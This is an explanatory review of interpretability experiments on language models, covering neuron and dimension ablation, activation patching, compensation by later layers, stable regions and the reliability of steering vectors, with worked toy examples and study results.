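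*I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs* covers models of the right size, from DistilGPT2 to Phi-1.5, but only records their activations. Its author trained linear classifiers to recognise stages of processing, such as decision-like behaviour, and found that rotating the activations hardly affected their accuracy. The author infers that the information isn't in individual dimensions. In a detailed reply, a commenter points out that this inference depends on whether the classifiers were retrained after the rotation. A retrained linear classifier can rotate its weights to match, so it would do equally well even if one dimension had originally held all the information. The commenter also recommends testing on whole families of prompts that the classifier has never seen.

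*Each Llama3-8b text uses a different random subspace*, a forum post about a larger model, stacks the residual vectors from every layer and token of a text into one matrix and extracts the directions along which they are largest. The directions that matter differ from text to text, so a study based on one prompt could identify something that is important there and almost nowhere else.

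## Twelve neurons tested on rephrasings, other questions and three model families

The Gemma-2-2B study did not test its neurons on a second city. A better-known demonstration by the AI company Goodfire raises a similar question about what a group of neurons does beyond one prompt. Goodfire asked Qwen3-32B, a large open model, a riddle about the Pride Lands, the setting of *The Lion King*, and the model answered "Scar", the film's villain. After Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", the film's hero, and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left that probability at 0.91. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, calls this a genuine causal experiment and asks how much of such a group is necessary for the effect.

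The demonstration illustrates "Neural Networks Are Already Clean", an essay in which the Goodfire researcher Nick Cammarata argues that single neurons are far easier to understand than most of the field believes. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, he estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B that about 90% of "neuron poles" (apparently a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main function. Neel Nanda objected that the essay defines a single meaning too loosely. He also worries, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, that a neuron with a harmless meaning could do something quite different in combination with others.

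The Lion King test can't settle that dispute, because it removes all 18 neurons together. Goodfire has not published how it chose the size of the group, what it replaced the neurons' values with, or what smaller parts of the group do.

### Every subset of a group

Yavuz worked with models of 0.6 to 1.7 billion parameters and new groups of 12 neurons, so the results neither confirm nor refute Goodfire's. Every edit changes MLP neurons only at the last token of the prompt. The effect of an edit is the percentage by which it reduces the logit margin, which is the right answer's lead over its rival. If an edit cuts the lead from 4 logits to 1, the effect is 75%. At 100% the two answers are tied, and above 100% the rival leads, which counts as a flip.

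To choose each group, Yavuz ranked neurons by the same kind of gradient-based estimate used in the Gemma-2-2B study, then edited neurons one at a time and measured the effect. Each group combines the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate. Yavuz chose each group using one wording of a question and then kept it fixed.

Yavuz measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons, editing the neurons in each subset and leaving the others alone. Goodfire's 18 neurons have 262,144 subsets.

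Testing every subset shows which ones are minimal, meaning that they flip the answer but no smaller part of them does. Suppose that editing neurons A, B, C and D lowers the margin by 3, 2, 2 and 1 logits, and that these effects add up. If the original margin is 3.5, editing A and D together flips the answer, and so does editing B and C. These pairs share no neuron, so no single neuron is indispensable. If the margin is 4.5, the minimal subsets are {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C, D}, and any two of them share a neuron.

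### A group that passes the usual checks

In the first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities. Each question offered two options, such as "A. Paris / B. Stockholm", and followed three worked examples. Zeroing the 12 selected neurons cut the margin between the right and wrong letters by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The neurons' individual effects added up almost perfectly to the group's effect (R² = 0.99), and no pair's combined effect differed noticeably from the sum of its two separate effects.

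The subsets also kept almost the same order of strength on reworded questions, with rank correlations between 0.96 and 1.00. On ten new capital questions, the fixed group still cut the margin by 24%. Neuron 692 in layer 14 had the strongest effect on all ten original questions, and still did when the two options were swapped. When Yavuz repeated the selection on the ten new questions, it ranked first on all of them.

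When Yavuz replaced the neurons' values with values from other capital questions, the margin changed by 1% or less, whether the other question had the same correct letter or the opposite one. So there is no sign that the neurons store knowledge about capitals, or even that they carry the choice between A and B.

This is because their values barely differ between questions. A typical value has a size of 2.53 and deviates by 0.12 from the neuron's average on other questions. Zeroing a neuron therefore changes its value about 20 times as much as copying in a value from another question. If the effect grows in proportion to the change, copying should move the margin by only about 1.3%, up on some questions and down on others, which is close to what Yavuz measured.

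A nearly constant signal can pass each of the usual checks:

- **Size of effect.** Zeroing removes about the same large amount on every question, whatever the question asks.
- **Random neurons.** Most neurons have little influence on the margin, so removing 12 at random costs little.
- **Additivity.** Each selected neuron accounts for a small part of the margin, and a network's responses to small changes tend to add up.
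- **Rephrasing.** The constant is still there in the reworded question, and the edit removes it again.
- **New questions.** The same constant is present there too.

Transfer to new questions is evidence against the idea that the neurons store particular facts, because a neuron that stored the capital of France should matter much less on a question about Sweden.

The constant supported whichever letter was correct. If it only raised the logit of "A", removing it would hurt when A was right and help when B was right. Its support for both letters suggests that it strengthens a preference other parts of the model have already formed, perhaps through normalisation or through later layers that respond more strongly when it is present. Yavuz did not trace the mechanism.

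Yavuz makes the suitably narrow claim that there is no evidence that these neurons carry content specific to each question. The result doesn't rule out other kinds of information, because all the replacement values came from two-option questions about capitals. The neurons might have very different values in a poem or a computer program, in which case they could indicate the type of task. Replacing their values with ones from such texts would test that.

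### What this means for zeroing one dimension

Zeroing a residual dimension can mislead in the same way, and normalisation adds a further problem. Suppose that in the earlier example vector, whose other entries are all +1 or −1, dimension 731 is always between 29 and 31. Changing it from 30 to 0 makes every other entry about 20% larger after normalisation, while changing it from 30 to 31 makes them only about 1% smaller. Setting the dimension to 0 might therefore alter the answer on many prompts and all their rephrasings, even if it carries no information about Rome or Italy.

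The massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, with values in the hundreds or thousands, were an extreme case of this. Zero and realistic replacements also disagree for the capital neurons, whose values are smaller.

Recording the dimension on a few dozen comparable prompts before editing it would show how much of its value is constant. If replacing its value with values from other prompts has no effect, the change may have been too small to matter, so it would be useful to report the size of both changes alongside their effects.

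### From "Scar" to "Simba" in smaller models

For the second study, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that each require two facts. "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" leads from the film to Simba, then to Scar. The middle step, Simba, is called the bridge. Another question leads from the Eiffel Tower through France to Paris.

Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-3-1B gave nearly all the separate facts correctly but combined them correctly in only 11 or 12 of the 20 chains. When they failed, they typically gave the bridge, such as "Denmark" for the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set. Yavuz kept the chains in which a model got both facts right and answered the full question correctly with a margin of at least 1 logit.

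The main experiment patches 12 neurons by copying their values from a run on the first half of the question ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") into a run on the full question. The effects and correlations in the table are medians over chains or pairs of chains.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Answer flips to the bridge | 10 | 10 | 8 |
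| Generated answer begins with the bridge | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Flips after patching 12 random neurons | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Effect of the patch on the margin | 152% | 189% | 182% |
| Effect with values from an unrelated chain | 85% | 92% | 85% |
| Effect of the same neurons on other chains | 18% | 9% | 11% |
| Rank correlation of subset effects on rephrasings | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The patch raised the logit of the bridge ("Simba") by a median of 4.1 and lowered that of the right answer ("Scar") by 3.7.

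This test differs from Goodfire's, though. In the run that supplies the values, the model is about to answer "Simba", so the neurons whose values are copied may be ones that raise the logit of "Simba". Copying their values could then change the answer even if the model never represents Simba while working out who killed his father. Removing neurons, by contrast, doesn't bring in an answer from another run.

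Yavuz also selected groups for their effect when zeroed, which is probably closer to what Goodfire did. Zeroing them lowered the right answer's logit by a median of 5.4 and raised the bridge's by 2.7, but the bridge's logit rose by only 0.5 in Qwen3-1.7B. That model's published outputs begin with the bridge in 7 of 11 chains. For the question of where the painter of the Mona Lisa was born, zeroing produced "France", which is neither the answer nor the bridge.

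Some of the flips are also less dramatic than the change from "Scar" to "Simba". When asked which country the Beatles' home city is in, the patched Qwen3-1.7B answered "Liverpool, England", which still contains the right answer. On the Mona Lisa question, it began a sentence about Leonardo da Vinci that may well have gone on to name Italy. Yavuz notes that the count describes only how an answer begins.

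### How many neurons a flip needs

The full group flipped the answer in 28 chains across the three models. One neuron was enough in 8 of these (one chain in Qwen3-1.7B, four in Llama-3.2-1B and three in Gemma-3-1B). The smallest sufficient subset had a median size of four neurons in Qwen and two in each of the other models. The Lion King chain needed the median four neurons in Qwen, but eight in Llama and seven in Gemma.

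The eight single-neuron flips are the study's closest match to an edit of one dimension. They show that replacing one neuron's value at one token with its value from another prompt can reverse an answer in a small model. But they are best cases, because Yavuz picked the smallest subset from thousands of tries, on the same wording used to select the neurons.

Rounding could make some subsets look sufficient when they are not. The runs used bfloat16, and the largest difference between repeated measurements of the same subset ranged from 0.125 to 0.5 logits, depending on the model. A difference of 0.5 matters when the original margin may be as small as 1. After Yavuz tightened the rules, partly to stop counting exact ties as flips, three of the smallest sizes changed.

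The effect usually grew gradually as Yavuz added neurons. On average, a subset produced about 80% of the sum of its neurons' individual effects, perhaps partly because later layers compensate. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had a combined effect that clearly differed from the sum. This is slightly relevant to Nanda's worry about combinations, but the selection method favours neurons that matter individually, so it could easily miss a pair that has no effect until both neurons change.

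In *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) also found that editing a few units can be enough to change a model's behavior, though their units were entries of attention-head outputs rather than MLP neurons. Across 12 tasks and three models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, changing 1 to 64 units typically made a model perform a task without examples in the prompt. These edits were more general than the patches for single chains, because they had to work on test items not used to choose the units.

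They were also more carefully tuned. Ernst and colleagues adjusted the strength of each unit separately and repeatedly revised which units to include. In an English–French task, they examined units from the 16 with the highest estimated benefit, and some lowered the right answer's logit when edited alone. The number of units an edit needs therefore depends partly on how well the experimenter chooses the strengths.

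### Separate groups that do the same job

Yavuz found at least two flipping subsets with no neuron in common in 17 of the 28 chains: 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. In those chains, a subset that flips the answer is not the only place to intervene. The evidence is a little indirect, because Yavuz identified the separate subsets from logit margins and did not check them by generating text. Yavuz did run that check on four small subsets for the Lion King chain in Qwen. All four produced "Simba", and all four contained the same two neurons.

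Separate alternatives were more common when the model was less sure of its answer. They existed in 13 of the 15 chains with an original margin below 4 logits, and in 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz picked the cut-off after seeing the Qwen results, so calls this comparison exploratory. The same chain can also be counted up to three times, once for each model.

Simple arithmetic may explain much of the pattern. If effects add up, two separate subsets can each flip the answer only if together they lower the margin by more than twice its original size. In the example with neurons A to D, the total effect is 8 logits, which is more than twice 3.5 but less than twice 4.5, so the separate pairs disappear at the higher margin. The real effects don't add up perfectly, so the exact limit differs, but a larger margin still makes separate alternatives harder to find. The pattern therefore needn't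 mean that a confident model keeps its answer in one place.

Yavuz tested every subset of the 12 neurons, but none that included the model's thousands of other neurons. A group that looks unique among the 12 may therefore have alternatives elsewhere in the model.

### Damage from unrelated questions

If the patch works because it brings in "Simba", values from an unrelated question should have much less effect. Yavuz tested this by filling the same neurons with values from the full question of another chain. The margin still fell by 85% to 92%, leaving the typical answer nearly tied with the bridge. That is about half the drop produced by the matching values. In Qwen, the 95% confidence interval for the median runs from 2% to 140%, so the unrelated values must have put the bridge ahead in some chains.

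The models' ordinary mistakes suggest that this may be because the bridge is often the second most likely answer, like the states in Arora and colleagues' capital questions, so anything that weakens "Scar" produces "Simba". Goodfire's random control doesn't rule out the same explanation for its 18 neurons. Yavuz therefore doesn't claim that the groups encode only the bridge.

The damage distinguishes these neurons from the ones in the capital study. Their values change with the question, and the change matters. In the groups selected by zeroing in Qwen3-1.7B, unrelated values did about as much harm as zeros (137% against 131%). Together, the two studies make zeroing hard to defend as a substitute for resampling, since the two methods gave similar results on one set of neurons and completely different results on the other.

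### Rephrasings and other chains

When the question was reworded, the subsets kept nearly the same order of strength, with median rank correlations of 0.97 or 0.98. This is good evidence that the neurons' relative importance doesn't depend on the exact wording. But a rank correlation doesn't measure the size of the effects. If rewording halved every effect, the correlation would still be 1, though many answers might no longer flip.

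The 4,095 non-empty subsets aren't independent tests either. When effects roughly add up, the 12 neurons' individual effects largely determine those of every subset, and larger subsets tend to have larger effects on any wording. Even if the 12 neurons' effects on two prompts were unrelated numbers between 0 and 1, the expected rank correlation across subsets would be about 0.7. The measured correlations are well above that, but by less than a comparison with zero suggests. Reporting how often the same subset flips each rephrasing would answer the practical question more directly.

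The rephrasings were also fairly easy. Yavuz used only wordings on which the model still had a margin of at least 1 logit. All the prompts followed a question-and-answer format with three examples, so the edited position was probably the same kind of token each time. A conversation, or a sentence for the model to complete, would be a harder test.

Transfer to other chains was weak. Yavuz took the neurons selected for one chain and patched them in another, using values from the second chain's own first question. The median effect was between 9% and 18%, compared with 152% to 189% on the original chain. For the seven chains that all three models could answer, the median was only 1% to 3%. Some of this drop is a selection effect, because the larger figures come from the wording used to choose the neurons. But a drop this large would be hard to explain if the neurons handled bridges in general.

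Weak transfer is expected if the neurons help with *The Lion King* in particular, but it contradicts the idea that they perform a general step in two-part reasoning. The capital neurons showed the opposite pattern, transferring strongly to new questions but carrying no detectable content about any of them.

### Repeating the search in three models

Yavuz wrote down the main definitions and the criterion for success before the first run of the second study, then applied the same procedure to Llama and Gemma. Of the seven chains that all three models could answer, the patch flipped six in each model, so the result is unlikely to depend on something peculiar to Qwen.

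The procedure selected new neurons for every chain in every model, so the agreement across the three families shows only that a search for influential neurons succeeds in each. It doesn't show that any neuron carries over from one model to another. The neurons found in Llama might work differently from those in Qwen and still produce the same counts. To test for a shared mechanism, one would have to match neurons by what activates them and what they write to the residual stream, then predict, before editing any of them, which ones will flip an answer.

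The evidence is also limited to a single-author preprint with at most 11 chains per model and one random group per chain. Even if the random groups were independent, finding no flips in 32 of them is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. The random neurons were matched to the selected ones by layer but not by the size of the change. Yavuz has published the code, questions and saved results, so others can add more random groups, including ones that receive equally large edits.

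## How an edit can mislead: side routes, compensation and insensitivity

Random controls and repeated wordings, like those in Yavuz's study, show whether an effect is reliable. But a reliable effect can come from a part of the model that plays no role in ordinary use, and editing a part that matters a good deal can consistently leave the output unchanged.

### An edit can open an unused route

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network small enough to check by hand. It takes a number x, computes the hidden state (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second entry plus the third, so the output is always x. The third entry carries x to the output, while the first also holds x but has no effect on the output. The second entry would change the output if it varied, but it is always 0.

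Suppose the network is running on x = 1 and the experimenter patches in values from a run on x = 3.

| Edit | Hidden state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the first entry | (3, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the second entry | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Patch the third entry | (1, 0, 3) | 3 |
| Patch along an equal mixture of the first two | (2, 1, 1) | 3 |
| Set the second entry to 5 | (1, 5, 1) | 11 |

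The mixture is the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0). The x = 3 state has a component of 2.12 along it and the x = 1 state has a component of 0.71, so the patch moves the x = 1 state by the difference, 1.41, which adds 1 to each of the first two entries. The second entry counts double in the output, so the output rises from 1 to 3, as if the patch had replaced x. This happens because the first entry differs between the two runs and the second affects the output, although neither normally carries the signal from x to the output.

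The last row is closest to a typical single-dimension edit. Patching the second entry does nothing, because it is 0 in both runs, but setting it to 5 adds 10 to the output. Adding to a dimension can therefore have a large effect even if the model never uses that dimension for the task. To detect this, one can record the dimension's values on a few dozen prompts and patch in only values from that range. If the output changes only for values outside the range, the effect probably runs through a route that is normally inactive.

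Patching a single dimension with a realistic value is safer but can still mislead. Rotating the first two axes of the toy network by 45 degrees makes the output x − x + x, with one term from each entry. Patching only the first entry gives 3 − 1 + 1 = 3, while patching the first two together gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1. The single patch changes the output because it breaks a cancellation that holds on every ordinary input. For a neuron, one can check for this by also patching the whole MLP layer. If patching the neuron changes the answer but patching the whole layer doesn't, other neurons normally cancel its contribution. For a residual dimension, one could patch it together with the dimensions most strongly correlated with it.

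### The same effect in GPT-2

Makelov and his co-authors found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. Given a sentence in which Mary and John visit a store and John then hands over some milk, the model correctly names "Mary" as the recipient. Earlier work had found that the MLP in layer 8 contributes almost nothing to this task, but the team still searched its 3,072 neurons for a direction that carries the order of the two names. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it has the desired effect on the output.

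An MLP layer has many possible misleading directions. Its 3,072 neurons write to only 768 residual dimensions, so there is a null space of at least 2,304 dimensions in which the neurons' contributions to the residual stream cancel exactly. Any direction splits into a part in the null space and a part at right angles to it, in the rowspace.

The patches came from sentences with the two names in the opposite order. In the table, 100% means that "Mary" and "John" end up tied on average.

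| What the patch replaces at the last token | Reduction in the margin | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons of the layer-8 MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in that MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the rowspace part of that direction | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole residual vector after layer 8 | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part that three later attention heads read | 127.5% | 63.1% |

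Editing the MLP direction removed nearly half the margin, but replacing all the neurons' activations slightly increased it. Removing the direction's null-space part, which can't influence the output by itself, also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Both results match the pattern in the toy network. The test sentences used new names, objects and templates, so the effect was not just overfitting to the training sentences. Makelov and colleagues found a stronger direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers, so finding such a direction is poor evidence that training put anything there.

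The residual direction held up much better. Together, the later layers read every part of the residual stream, so it has no true null space. The researchers instead kept only the part of the direction that is read by three attention heads that copy the right name, and most of the effect remained. They recommend searching in the residual stream because everything an earlier layer adds at that position has to pass through it. This is reassuring for edits to residual dimensions, but two dimensions can still cancel each other, as in the rotated toy network.

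"Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?" reports directions in single MLP layers of GPT2-XL that changed the model's answer about the Eiffel Tower from "Paris" to "Rome". The effect disappeared when the researchers patched only the part of the direction in the rowspace of the MLP's output weights, or when they patched the whole MLP activation.

### Is it an illusion?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They reproduced the main GPT-2 results (the residual direction flipped about 70% of answers and the MLP direction 4%) but interpret them differently.

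The reply's main argument is that the rowspace test also rejects the third entry of the toy network, which actually carries x. Part of that axis lies in the null space, and patching with the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), keeps only 20% of the effect. This figure depends on leaving the remaining part at its shortened length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. According to a footnote in the reply, rescaling should weaken the effect further, but the arithmetic gives an output of 3, which is the full effect.

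Rescaling doesn't fix the test in the toy network, though, because the misleading mixture then keeps its full effect too. Without rescaling, the mixture keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third entry keeps. The toy network has only one output, so every rowspace part lies along (0, 2, 1), and the test can't distinguish a good direction from a misleading one. In GPT-2 the rowspace has up to 768 dimensions, so the test can be informative there, but the reply is right that failing it doesn't prove a direction is misleading.

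Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because editing the direction flips 4% of answers, which they see as almost no effect. They point out that the margin can halve when the right answer's probability falls only from 0.505 to 0.5025. This is true, but GPT-2's average margin on these sentences is about 3.5 logits, so a 46.7% reduction is roughly 1.6 logits. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, and three with effects of this size would reliably flip the answer.

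The reply's criticism of the factual experiment is more convincing. Each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts, so it may have learned only to produce that one answer.

The two groups still disagree about whether contributions that always cancel are part of how a model works. One can describe the toy network equally well as computing x or x − x + x. Makelov and colleagues admit that the field has no agreed definition of the true explanation. They prefer to treat the MLP as idle, because misleading directions appear even with random weights and because exact cancellation in layer after layer seems unlikely. Wu and colleagues regard such directions as real facts about the network's geometry. On either view, one can say that editing a unit *can* change the answer. The stronger claim that the model uses this unit to reach the answer also requires patching the whole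 layer.

### When later layers compensate

An edit can also remove something important yet barely change the output. One cause is that later layers can compensate, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. When they ablated an attention layer in their 7-billion-parameter model, a later attention layer often increased its support for the same answer. Some later MLP blocks, which normally lower the leading answer's score, also lowered it less.

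Such responses make the total effect of an ablation smaller than its direct effect, which excludes them. Across 1,209 factual prompts, they restored about 70% of the lost logit at the middle layers. At that rate, removing a layer that directly contributes 3 logits would lower the score by only about 0.9, so measuring only the total effect would underestimate the layer's contribution.

These experiments removed whole layers, so the 70% doesn't carry over to a single dimension. Researchers had suspected that compensation came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network, but the experiments rule that out because this model was trained without it.

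Some compensation needs no response from later blocks. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) traces part of it to the final LayerNorm. Removing an attention head's output usually shortens the residual vector, so LayerNorm divides by a smaller number and enlarges what remains. The divisor shrank on 91% of the tokens examined with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. When an edit changes a single dimension, this effect matters only if that dimension's value is far larger than the others.

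Two recent studies disagree somewhat about what happens inside the later blocks. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that they don't react to damage in any special way. Suppose unit A adds 3 logits to an answer and unit B always subtracts half of what A adds. Removing A also removes B's subtraction, so the score falls by 1.5 instead of 3, and B seems to have compensated for the loss. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation are different doses of the same intervention, and removing half of A's contribution should halve the amount B subtracts.

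*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) found something like this in Pythia-410M, where removing ten attention heads that retrieve information eliminated almost all of the opposition to them. But it also found backup heads that contributed more when the retrieval heads were fully removed, and barely responded when the experiment cut only the direct connection between the two. So the backup heads seem to respond to changes in the wider computation, which a fixed opposition to one input doesn't explain.

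Checking for compensation in a small experiment takes one extra run. One saves the outputs of all later attention and MLP blocks from the unedited run, then repeats the edit with those outputs held fixed. If the margin falls by 2 logits with the blocks fixed and by 0.3 when they are free to respond, the dimension had a direct effect and the model compensated for it. For a change of Δ in dimension k at the last token, the direct effect on the margin is approximately

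$$\Delta\,\frac{g_k\,(W_{\text{right},k}-W_{\text{rival},k})}{\text{RMS}(x)}$$

where x is the final residual vector, as before. A direct effect near zero doesn't show that the dimension is idle, however. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects and almost no direct ones, because later blocks do something with their output first. Compensation along those indirect routes is harder to detect. One way is to repeat the edit while also ablating the later blocks whose outputs changed most.

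### Small edits may stay inside a stable region

A model can also be insensitive to a small edit without compensating for it. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took the last-token residual vectors A and B that two prompts produce after the first layer. They replaced A with A + α(B − A), moving in a straight line from A (α = 0) to B (α = 1), and measured how far the final residual vector moved at 50 points along the line.

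One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very", which the model continues with "quiet", and "The house at the end of the street was in", which it continues with "a". For this and two other pairs with different continuations, the output of Qwen2-0.5B barely changed at first, changed sharply within a short stretch, and then barely changed again. The margin between the two continuations followed a similar curve. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions.

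The researchers repeated the test on 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts, using three Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and two OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion. The jumps were typically sharper in the larger models. In OLMo, the jumps became sharper during training, while an untrained model's response was almost linear. The researchers saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models. Gemma was an exception, so a null result in Gemma-2-2B may need another explanation.

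They also suggest, on thinner evidence, that each region corresponds to a meaning, because three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight lines. They scaled each curve by its own total change, so even a large change in the output would give a straight line if it happened evenly. The contrast was also weaker in larger Qwen2 models.

Stable regions would make a null result from patching one dimension almost inevitable. Two unrelated versions of the example vector, with entries of +1 or −1, differ by 2 in about 1,024 entries, so the distance between them is about 64. Patching one of those entries moves the vector by 2 and covers only 1/1,024 of the way from A to B. Even if the dimension is one of hundreds that together carry the difference between the prompts, patching it alone would leave the state deep inside the first flat part.

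The same geometry can make a large edit look more meaningful than it is. If adding 14 to one dimension flips the answer, the edit may have crossed a boundary that changes of the same size in many other directions would also cross. Janiak and colleagues moved only between vectors that real prompts had produced, so their results don't show how far away the boundary lies along a single axis.

To test for this, an experimenter can increase the dose in small steps, both along the dimension and along matched random directions, and plot the margin at each step, stopping before the text collapses. The line from A to B serves as a positive control because it shows where the output jumps on these prompts. The experimenter can then move most of the way to the jump, say to α = 0.4 if the jump comes at 0.45, and patch the single dimension from there. If this patch brings the jump closer than patches to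 other dimensions do, the dimension contributes to the difference even though it had no visible effect on its own.

### A readable signal that gives no control

A dimension may track a property almost perfectly and still be useless for changing the model's behaviour. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (*Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, 2026) studied this in Gemma-2-2B-it, the chat version of Gemma-2-2B. They asked it 50 questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 matched questions about real things. The model invented answers to about 70% of the questions about fake things.

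Its activations nevertheless distinguished the two kinds of question. From layer 5 onwards, a linear classifier scored every fake question above every real one when tested on questions it had not been trained on. A single neuron, number 578 in layer 15, separated them with 88% accuracy.

Acting on these signals was much less successful. Ablating the 500 neurons in layer 15 that best separated fake from real didn't change the model's behaviour. One sparse-autoencoder feature responds to unfamiliar names, but strengthening it by up to 50 times didn't increase refusals. Adding the average difference between fake and real activations made the model refuse less often.

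The classifier may be detecting something simpler than the model's knowledge. The length of a name's embedding, before any layer has run, identified fake names with 83% accuracy, perhaps because invented names consist of rare tokens. Galeone and colleagues point out that one attention head also separates obscure real names from famous ones. Token rarity would also produce that separation, so it doesn't show whether the classifier is detecting knowledge.

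The failed ablation doesn't prove that the 500 neurons are irrelevant either. Many parts of the model contained the same information, so others could have supplied it, and later layers could have compensated.

The researchers also built directions from the unembedding weights. Their detection direction favours cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" over confident ones such as "The", and their refusal direction favours words such as "No" and "cannot". The cosine similarity between the two was 0.12, compared with about 0.02 for typical unrelated directions, and ranged from 0.13 to 0.20 in three other models. But this number doesn't predict behaviour. Llama-3.2-1B had the highest similarity, 0.20, and its two directions were still nearly at right angles, yet it refused all the questions about fake things without any edit.

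"Failed control" is also a little too strong. Adding the detection direction in layers 20 to 25 reduced invented answers from about 70% to 40%, and the model refused no real questions. Turning the direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction raised refusals on a new set of subtler fakes from 13% to 60%. It's unclear how much the turn itself helped, because in a preliminary test on 20 fakes, the original direction produced 17 refusals and the turned one produced 18.

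For comparison, the study includes a behaviour that one direction both detects and controls. Gemma normally puts markdown code markers around JSON output. The edit added the difference between the unembedding weights for an opening brace and for the code marker. It removed the markers on all 32 test questions, although it was only 0.6% as long as the activation vector. None of 100 random directions of the same length had this effect, so the share of random directions that would work is probably below about 4% (95% confidence). Ten directions built from unrelated pairs of tokens also failed.

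With 100 random directions, this experiment has many more matched controls than most of those above, and it rules out the size of the edit as the explanation. But the researchers designed their direction to raise the brace's score relative to the code marker's, and they added it in the last six of 26 layers, so much of its effect may go straight to the logits. The controls also cover only JSON formatting, not the harder case of invented answers.

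If a dimension seems to detect fake names, a small experiment can test whether it does and whether it also controls refusals, using questions that weren't used to find it. Researchers first measure how well the dimension's value separates fake names from real ones, compared with a trivial cue such as the length of the embedding. They then patch its typical value on questions about fake names into questions about real ones, and vice versa, and make equally large changes to other dimensions for comparison. The experiment also needs an edit that does change refusals, such as one along the refusal direction. If that edit works and the dimension's patch doesn't, the procedure can detect control over refusals, and the dimension has none at the size of change tested.

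## Whether effects carry over to other prompts and other models

Someone who edits dimension 731 and reports that the effect "replicated" could mean four different things:

- Same unit, new prompts: the same edit in the same model also works on prompts that played no part in choosing it.
- Same procedure, new model: repeating the whole search in another model also finds a dimension with this effect.
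- Matched unit across seeds: a model trained in the same way from different random starting weights (a different seed) has a dimension that behaves like 731, usually under another number.
- Same general pattern across families: models from different developers share a broad regularity, such as outlier dimensions that favour common words, whichever dimensions those are.

An effect can replicate across models but not across prompts. Yavuz's search found influential neurons in three model families, but the groups of 12 neurons it selected rarely worked on a second question.

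The main studies of reliability edit whole directions or subspaces, or compare neurons. They show how far activation edits can be trusted in general, but they don't test single residual dimensions.

### The same direction on other inputs

In 2024, most evaluations of steering vectors reported only their average effect. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on each prompt separately, using 40 sets of two-option questions and two models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat. Most of the question sets were about a chat model's opinions and personality.

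To build a vector, they recorded the residual vector at the answer letter, once for the answer that shows the behaviour and once for the opposite answer, and averaged the differences over many questions. They then added the vector at the last token at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the margin between the two letters. They measured the vector's effect as the slope of a straight line fitted to these margins. A slope of 1 means each added copy of the vector raises the margin by 1 logit, and a negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. They used separate questions for each step, with 40% for building the vector, 10% for choosing the layer and 50% for testing.

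For every behaviour, the slopes varied widely from question to question, and some were negative. In several datasets, the vector had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions. The test questions came from the same dataset as those used to build the vector, so unfamiliar types of prompt can't explain these results.

The answer format explains part of the variation. The researchers had assigned the target behaviour to "A" and "B" equally often, but the models were easier to steer when it was assigned to one letter than the other, and often when it was "Yes" rather than "No". Suppose a vector adds 0.5 logits to whichever option shows the behaviour and 1 logit to "A" regardless of its content. The behaviour's margin over the other option then rises by 1.5 when the behaviour is option A and falls by 0.5 when it is option B. The average effect is +0.5, although the vector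 steers away from the behaviour on half of the questions. The letter that made steering easier differed between datasets, and in many of them most of the variation had no known cause.

Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts, telling the model to show more or less of the behaviour. Steering that worked well on a dataset without the instructions generally also worked well with them (rank correlation 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen), although the average effect was weaker. These correlations compare whole datasets, so they don't show whether the vector kept working on the same questions. Transfer also tended to be worse when the instructions had changed the model's behaviour more. This is a practical problem, because people usually want to steer a model towards something it doesn't already do.

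Changing the type of prompt used to build a steering vector may not make it reliable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) compared vectors built from several types of prompt, using 250 examples to build each vector and 500 to test it. Every type raised the average margin, but 29% to 43% of the test examples moved in the wrong direction. In the six datasets that were hardest to steer, about half did.

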